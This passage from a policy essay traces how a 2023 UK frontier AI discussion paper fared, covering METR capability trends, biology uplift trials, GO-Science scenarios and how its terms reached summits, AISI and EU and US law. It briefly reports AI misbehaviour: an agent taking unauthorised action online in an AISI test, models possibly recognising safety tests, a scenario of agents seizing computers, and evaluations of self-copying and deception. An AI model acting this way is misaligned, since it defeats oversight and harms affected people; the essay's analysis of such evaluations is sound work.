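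Agents have improved greatly since then. In March 2025 the best models in METR's tests succeeded half the time on tasks that take a skilled person about an hour. In November 2026 METR reported, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*, that public models reached up to 27 hours on a new and harder set of tasks. It estimated that the length of task models could complete was doubling about every 3.6 months. Most of the tasks involve software and have answers that METR can check, so the result is weaker evidence about work where success is a matter of judgement, though METR found improvement there as well. Failing half the time would be unacceptable in many jobs, but an agent that always got stuck in loops could not complete tasks of this length at all.

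DSIT also wrote that no AI system could persist, copy itself and adapt online without human help. In December 2025 AISI published its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, based on two years of research on more than 30 leading systems. By then the best models could complete simplified versions of many of the steps required, but AISI thought they were unlikely to succeed in real-world conditions. The UK government's press release, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* (2025), also stressed that the tests were controlled. As far as anyone could tell, then, DSIT's statement was still true two years after it appeared. But agents improved quickly in 2026, so a year-old result now offers little reassurance.

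### The missing comparison in biology

Researchers have since compared language models with web search, a comparison DSIT found missing in 2023. In January 2024 the RAND Corporation published the results of an exercise in which teams planned biological attacks, some with a language model and some with only the internet. It found no statistically significant difference in how workable the plans were. The exercise did not test laboratory work, which DSIT had named as a significant barrier.

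Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, directly tested whether AI helps novices with laboratory work. In the summer of 2025, they randomly assigned 153 novices to work either with AI models or with the internet alone. The participants then attempted a series of tasks in a real laboratory that together resembled producing a virus from genetic material. Only four people in the AI group (5.2%) completed the core tasks, compared with five (6.6%) in the internet-only group.

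The trial is good evidence that the models of mid-2025 did not turn most beginners into competent virologists, but weaker evidence that they gave no help. So few people finished in either group that the trial could easily have missed a moderate benefit, and the group with AI did slightly better on four of the five individual tasks. When the researchers pooled the tasks, their best estimate was that AI made success about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from a modest disadvantage to more than double. DSIT's doubt about the extra danger from AI was reasonable, and the trial leaves the question open for people who already have laboratory training and for the much stronger models of late 2026.

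### A sum that does not work

DSIT's most specific numbers about the future are in a footnote on the cost of training. It starts from a reported $50 million for the computing power used to train GPT-4, assumes that spending triples every year, and arrives at $150 billion after seven years. The correct figure is lower:

$50 million × 3⁷ = $50 million × 2,187 ≈ $109 billion

A growth rate of 3.14 would give $150 billion, so DSIT may have rounded the rate after doing the calculation. In the main text, DSIT cites this footnote for the claim that developers would have to spend "hundreds of billions of pounds" on a single training run to sustain the trend past 2030, but even $150 billion was only about £120 billion at the time. Another year of tripling would bring the total into that range, but the footnote's calculation ends before then.

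The assumed growth rate affects the projection far more than the arithmetic error does. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (Cottier et al., 2024) estimated that the cost of the most expensive training runs had grown 2.4 times a year since 2016, and projected that the largest would cost more than $1 billion by 2027. At that rate, DSIT's $50 million becomes about $23 billion after seven years, roughly a fifth of the corrected figure. The results are still fairly close after three years, at $690 million with the 2.4 rate and $1.35 billion with DSIT's. Companies seldom publish the cost of a training run, so it will be hard to tell for some time which rate is more accurate. DSIT was right that costs would soon reach hundreds of millions or billions of dollars, but its 2030 figure was only an illustration.

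### Five scenarios for 2030

GO-Science wrote the five scenarios in Annex C, *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2024), so that officials could test policies against them. It therefore left out any new action by the British government, and it excluded largely benign futures because they would not test a policy much. Because GO-Science chose only difficult futures, readers can't use the scenarios to judge how likely a bad outcome is. GO-Science expected the real future to mix elements of all five.

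GO-Science built the scenarios from five uncertainties about how capable AI would be, who would control and have access to it, how safe it would be, how widely people would use it, and how well countries would cooperate. It gave each uncertainty two extreme outcomes, which makes 32 combinations. It removed the implausible ones, leaving 13, and experts voted to help choose the final five. GO-Science then scored each scenario on each uncertainty from 1 (low) to 5 (high). For access, a high score means open models and small developers are prominent, and a low score means a few large companies control the technology.

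| Uncertainty | AI Disappoints | AI Disrupts the Workforce | AI "Wild West" | Unpredictable Advanced AI | Advanced AI on a Knife's Edge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | 1 | 4 | 3 | 5 | 5 |
| Access | 1 | 1 | 5 | 5 | 1 |
| Safety | 4 | 5 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| Use | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| Global cooperation | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 |

Each scenario also has a list of "key turning points in 2025", which readers can now check.

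*AI Disappoints* seems to be the scenario least like the world in December 2026. In it, accuracy problems delay several prominent systems in 2025, investors flee and many start-ups fail. None of that happened, and AI can already do far more than it can in the scenario's version of 2030. The scenario's account of businesses struggling with old computer systems and a lack of skills is closer to what has happened, since many firms have been slow to adopt AI.

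In *AI Disrupts the Workforce*, a shortage of data centres pushes companies towards narrow systems, which automate office work, driving and some manual jobs. Instead, general models have driven most of the progress, and robots have lagged well behind software. AI has taken over a great deal of programming, as the scenario would suggest, but there is no clear sign yet of the widespread unemployment and poverty it describes. GO-Science gave the scenario a safety score of 5 despite those harms because the systems in it work as their operators intend, and it wanted to show that technically safe AI can still do a lot of damage to society.

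In the *"Wild West"* scenario, the market is crowded with moderately capable systems, and fraud and voice cloning are widespread. One of the turning points GO-Science imagined for 2025 was that AI products from authoritarian states would sell around the world. This came true almost at once, when the chatbot of the Chinese company DeepSeek became one of the most downloaded apps in the United States in January 2025. Criminals also use AI in the ways the scenario describes. But the best models are much better than "moderately capable", and a few American companies still lead.

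In the scenario *Unpredictable Advanced AI*, powerful agents pursue their tasks without regard for side effects, sometimes by taking over other people's computers. AISI has reported a real incident in which an agent took unauthorised action on the internet during a test with its safeguards disabled. In the scenario, though, the breakthrough comes from open developers who need little computing power, after a conflict disrupts the supply of chips in 2025. No such disruption happened, and the most capable agents came from large companies with enormous computing power.

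That leaves *Advanced AI on a Knife's Edge* as the closest match. In this scenario, a large company launches a system that it calls AGI, competitors are close behind, and only paying customers can use it. The system can work on one task for days or weeks. Evaluators don't know whether it behaves well or just recognises that they are testing it. Anthropic had already met a version of this problem in 2025, when Claude Sonnet 4.5's output during safety tests sometimes included remarks that it seemed to be in a test. GO-Science also expected a breakthrough in 2025 to calm fears that progress was slowing. Something similar happened with reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. The advance came mainly from how companies trained them, though, rather than from the new architecture that GO-Science had imagined.

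Other parts of the scenario don't match what has happened so far. No company has a system that can do almost any task and also work through robots, people don't use AI as widely as the score of 5 implies, and open models are much closer to the frontier than in the scenario. Some of the experts GO-Science consulted thought an outcome like this was implausible by 2030, while others thought it was plausible enough to plan for.

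## Which of the paper's terms did later summits, institutes and laws take up?

Most of the terms now associated with the discussion paper predate it. The UK government's guide to the summit, first published on 25 September 2023, already contained the definition of frontier AI and paired misuse with loss of control. DSIT last edited the web version of the guide six days after the paper came out, but the same wording appears in the earlier PDF, the UK government's *Introduction to the AI Safety Summit* (2023), which refers to a question session on 2 October as upcoming.

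The paper added societal harms as a third heading, along with the list of cross-cutting risk factors. A similar topic appeared in the summit programme that the UK government released on 16 October, which had roundtables on misuse, loss of control and the integration of frontier AI into society. The last of these covered elections, bias, crime and inequality. Officials were presumably working on both documents at the same time, so outsiders can't tell which included the topic first. The risk factors are more likely to be the paper's own contribution, because neither the guide nor the programme has a comparable list.

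The paper's influence is hard to trace because someone who wrote "frontier AI" or "loss of control" in 2024 may have got the words from the paper, from AI companies or from researchers who used them earlier. A citation of the paper is much better evidence of its influence than shared wording.

### At Bletchley Park

The governments at the summit adopted the British definition of frontier AI but widened it. In *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), 28 countries and the European Union defined the frontier of AI as highly capable general-purpose models, "as well as relevant specific narrow AI that could exhibit capabilities that cause harm". DSIT had excluded narrow systems from its definition, although some were within the summit's scope.

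The resulting sentence is clumsy because it mentions narrow systems between dashes, before the requirement to "match or exceed" today's most advanced models. It is unclear what that requirement would mean for narrow systems, since a protein-design tool can't match the range of a general model and could be dangerous without it. The governments probably meant the requirement to apply only to general models.

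The Declaration's account of the risks also follows the September guide. The governments wrote of "intentional misuse or unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent", and were especially worried about cybersecurity, biotechnology and the amplification of disinformation. Fairness, privacy and bias appear in an earlier paragraph, which welcomes the work of existing international forums. The Declaration resembles the discussion paper but does not cite it. The guide better explains the resemblance, because the paper was only a week old and such a large group of governments is unlikely to have reworked a negotiated text around it.

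Britain mentioned the paper in its own records of the summit. The UK government's *Chair’s Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) calls it "an initial step" under the objective of a shared understanding of the risks. A week later, a minister told Parliament that the paper and demonstrations by the Frontier AI Taskforce had informed the people attending, as recorded in the UK Parliament's *Update on the AI Safety Summit* (2023). Both are the host's account of its own work, and neither shows that another delegation used the paper. Both also report that participants found misuse, loss of control and sudden leaps in capability "particularly pressing". Three of the four roundtables on risk covered those topics, and the fourth covered society.

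The roundtable summaries in the UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023) match the paper's wording more closely. Participants in the session on loss of control, chaired by the Singaporean minister Josephine Teo, found "insufficient evidence to rule out" an existential threat from future frontier AI. GO-Science had used the same words in Annex A the week before. The British government published both texts, so the phrase very probably came from the annex or from officials who had worked on it. Marietje Schaake of Stanford, who chaired the session on society, reported that her group used "existential" differently, calling the societal risks of known systems an existential threat to democracy and human rights. Participants in a session on national policy listed misuse, loss of control and "wider societal harms" together, as the paper does.

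### The AI Safety Institute

The founding document of the AI Safety Institute (AISI), the UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), cites the discussion paper as the government's detailed account of the risks, then goes through misuse, societal harms and loss of control. It calls the terms "advanced AI" and "frontier AI" contested, and departs from the paper's scope by including narrow systems with a high potential for harm, to match the scope of the summit.

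In February 2024 the UK AI Safety Institute (AISI) cited the paper again in *AI Safety Institute approach to evaluations*, which set out its first testing priorities. The table compares both documents with the paper and with AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025.

| Discussion paper, October 2023 | Founding document, November 2023 | Testing priorities, February 2024 | Trends report, December 2025 |
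|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse | Dual-use capabilities | Misuse | Chemistry and biology; cyber |
| Societal harms | Societal impacts | Societal impacts | Societal impacts |
| Loss of control | Loss of control | Autonomous systems | Loss of control |
| Weak safeguards (among the risk factors) | System safety and security | Safeguards | Safeguards |

The last row shows most clearly that the risk factors mattered to the institute. DSIT had treated weak safeguards as a condition that makes other risks worse, and AISI made safeguards a separate area of testing. AISI also planned to compare the help bad actors get from a model with what they could get from an internet search, a comparison DSIT had found missing from studies of biological weapons.

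AISI was less faithful on loss of control. It wrote that the paper had set out "misuse, societal impacts, and autonomous systems", but the paper has no heading called "autonomous systems", and the new term changes the meaning. DSIT's section on loss of control had included people gradually handing over decisions to AI because it is cheap and convenient. AISI planned to test whether models could copy themselves, deceive people or create more capable models. These tests provide a good deal of evidence about dramatic losses of control but almost none about gradual ones. The choice made sense for a small team of testers, since nobody can measure a society's dependence on AI by examining one model before its release.

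The institute did do societal work at first. In one early test, it asked a language model to recommend careers to teenagers. The model recommended becoming a diplomat 93% of the time for a teenager who liked French and history and had affluent parents. When the parents were less affluent, it did so only 13% of the time and usually suggested becoming a historian instead.

On 14 February 2025 the Labour government elected the previous July took bias out of the institute's remit and renamed it the AI Security Institute. The government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* announced a new criminal misuse team, which would work with the Home Office on crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse, and said that the institute would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech". But Peter Kyle, the Technology Secretary, insisted that its work "won't change", and the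 institute's chair, Ian Hogarth, said that it had focused on security from the start.

That is hard to reconcile with the founding document, which included biased outputs and systemic discrimination in its list of things to test. Meyer (2025), reporting on the change for Fortune, also described societal risks such as bias as part of the original focus. In 2023 the government had defined AI security as protecting AI systems from attack, but "security" in the new name refers to national security and crime. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, who had criticised the narrow agenda of the 2023 summit, said he was "deeply concerned", according to The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*.

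Kyle (2025) told the chair of a parliamentary committee that other DSIT programmes would deal with bias, including one that funds technical and social remedies for discrimination. This largely restored the division of September 2023, when DSIT left bias to other bodies and focused the summit on misuse and loss of control. Kyle also kept loss of control as a concern, citing the International AI Safety Report when he wrote that risks might come "from the models themselves" as well as from malicious users.

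AISI still uses the heading "Societal impacts", but it covers less than DSIT's did. Its three topics in the *Frontier AI Trends Report* are political persuasion, emotional dependence on chatbots and the use of AI in critical infrastructure. AISI left out "more diffuse economic or environmental effects", and it doesn't cover bias or employment, two of the three topics DSIT had put under societal harms. The heading now also includes part of what DSIT had put under gradual loss of control. AISI found that developers were publishing more and more tools that let AI agents carry out financial transactions themselves, a small, measurable case of people handing over decisions.

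The institute's current AISI website lists alignment, control, autonomy, human influence and societal resilience among its research areas. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Singapore Consensus 2026*, a set of international research priorities, also has chapters called "Control" and "Societal Resilience" and a section on "Loss-of-control risk assessment". These terms are now common in the field, so their use in Singapore is not evidence that they were taken from the British paper.

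### The International AI Safety Report

On the last day of the Bletchley summit, Britain commissioned the *'State of the Science' Report to Understand Capabilities and Risks of Frontier AI* (2023), a scientific report with almost the same title as the discussion paper. Yoshua Bengio, one of the discussion paper's eight reviewers, would chair the report, advised by a panel of representatives from the countries at the summit, and AISI would provide the secretariat. The report would summarise existing research and make no policy recommendations.

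The project soon dropped "frontier" from its title. By February 2024 the UK AI Safety Institute was calling it the International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety. The interim version, published in May 2024, covered "general-purpose AI", meaning AI that can perform a wide variety of tasks. The full editions of January 2025 and February 2026, published as the International AI Safety Report, kept that term. It retains the breadth required by the British definition of frontier AI but does not require a model to match or exceed the most advanced ones, so a model stays within the report's scope when a better one appears.

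Bengio and his co-authors also regrouped the risks by how the harm comes about. Their "malicious use" category corresponds closely to DSIT's "misuse". Malfunctions, in the 2025 edition, include unreliable products, bias and loss of control. Systemic risks include job losses and market concentration, which DSIT had treated as a risk factor. The new scheme therefore splits up DSIT's "societal harms", placing bias under malfunctions and employment under systemic risks. DSIT had partly anticipated this by calling bias a kind of alignment problem. The 2026 edition concentrates on emerging risks at the frontier of capability and no longer has a separate section on bias.

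The interim version had a further group, called "cross-cutting risk factors", which it divided into technical and societal ones. DSIT's own list had nearly the same name and the same mix of technical and societal conditions. The paper is the most plausible source, since Bengio had reviewed it and DSIT's institute ran the secretariat. This group is the best evidence that the interim version adopted anything distinctive to the paper. The 2025 edition dropped the heading and covered much of the material in other chapters.

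Bengio also sits on AISI's advisory board. Another reviewer, Paul Christiano, became head of AI safety at the new US AI Safety Institute in April 2024. The US government renamed that institute too, in June 2025, as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. These appointments are weak evidence that the paper spread its ideas, because both men were already well known for their views on AI risk when DSIT asked them to review it, and governments were recruiting from a small group of experts.

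### Seoul, Paris and Delhi

The next summit, which Britain and South Korea hosted in May 2024, took up the paper's definition of frontier AI most fully. Sixteen companies, including OpenAI, Google and China's Zhipu AI, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments there. A note to the commitments defines frontier AI as "highly capable general-purpose AI models or systems" that can handle many kinds of task and that "match or exceed the capabilities present in the most advanced models".

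The commitments' definition differs from the discussion paper's only in adding "or systems", which brings in products built around a model, and omitting "today's", which makes it more natural to read the definition as moving with the technology. The commitments keep "match or", which DSIT had added to the industry's definition. Britain was a co-host, so the wording almost certainly came from DSIT, but it can't be credited to the paper in particular because the guide and the Declaration also contain those words.

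The companies also promised to set thresholds at which a model's severe risks would be intolerable unless reduced. The British definition of frontier AI had stopped mentioning danger in September 2023. The commitments brought it back as a separate test, which determines what a company must do about a model that already counts as frontier.

The statement from the Paris AI Action Summit in February 2025 shifted the subject to "inclusive and sustainable" AI and did not define frontier AI. Britain and the United States declined to sign it. Britain said, among other reasons, that the statement did not deal sufficiently with national security. At the AI Impact Summit in Delhi a year later, companies made another set of voluntary commitments with "frontier AI" in the name. The term now mostly identified a group of companies, and the commitments concerned sharing data about how people use AI and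 testing models in more languages rather than the dangers discussed at Bletchley Park.

### Numbers in law

The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, puts extra duties on general-purpose models with "systemic risk". A model falls into that class if it has "high-impact capabilities", which the Act defines as those that "match or exceed the capabilities recorded in the most advanced general-purpose AI models". This definition is still relative and closely resembles the British one. Lawmakers also needed a test that a developer could apply before a model was finished, so the Act presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). A developer can argue that its model is an exception, and the European Commission can add models below the threshold to the class or change the threshold.

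There is good evidence that the EU AI Act's wording is linked to Bletchley. The EU had joined the Bletchley Declaration, and its negotiators reached political agreement on the Act the following month. The industry's July 2023 definition used only "exceed", which suggests that "match or exceed" came from the British version. The Act's preamble also refers to "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent", which it attributes to international approaches. That phrase appears word for word in the Declaration but not in the discussion paper, so it more likely reached the Act through the Declaration.

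The American laws draw on a different source, President Biden's executive order on AI of 30 October 2023. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with "a quantity of computing power greater than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations", the same words the order used for its reporting requirement. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but state laws kept its threshold. California counts computing power used in later fine-tuning as well as in the original training, and reserves the heaviest duties for developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

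New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act, which contained a more complicated test, in June 2025. A model qualified if its training took more than 10²⁶ operations and cost over $100 million in computing power, or if a developer spent more than $5 million training it on the output of a frontier model. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December after agreeing amendments that brought it close to California's law, with the same computing power threshold and revenue test.

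| Text | What puts a model at the frontier |
|---|---|
| Discussion paper, 2023 | It matches or exceeds today's most advanced models |
| Seoul commitments, 2024 | It matches or exceeds the most advanced models |
| EU AI Act, 2024 | It matches or exceeds the most advanced models; presumed above 10²⁵ operations |
| California's SB 53, 2025 | Its training took more than 10²⁶ operations |
| New York's RAISE Act, as amended | Its training took more than 10²⁶ operations |

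California's lawmakers defined the danger separately, as "catastrophic risk". The term covers events that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage, where a frontier model gives expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, commits a serious crime or cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or evades the control of its developer or user. These categories are close to the two in the September guide, misuse and loss of control, and again leave out societal harms. Many American researchers and companies were using the same two categories in 2023, so a common source explains the similarity better than the British paper does.

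Under a fixed threshold, a developer's duties don't lapse merely because a rival has moved ahead. GPT-4, for example, has long since fallen behind the frontier. The research group Epoch AI estimates that its training took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, which still puts it above the European threshold and well below the American one.

California's definition of a frontier model, which is based on the computing power used in training, could miss capable models as algorithms improve. DSIT reported in the discussion paper that better algorithms had roughly halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance each year. At that rate, the computing power needed falls tenfold in about 3.3 years. A developer that needed 10²⁶ operations in 2025 could then reach the same performance with 10²⁵ by early 2029, and the new model would fall outside the definition. The legislature allowed for this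 by requiring the state's technology department to consider each year, starting by January 2027, whether the definition needs updating.
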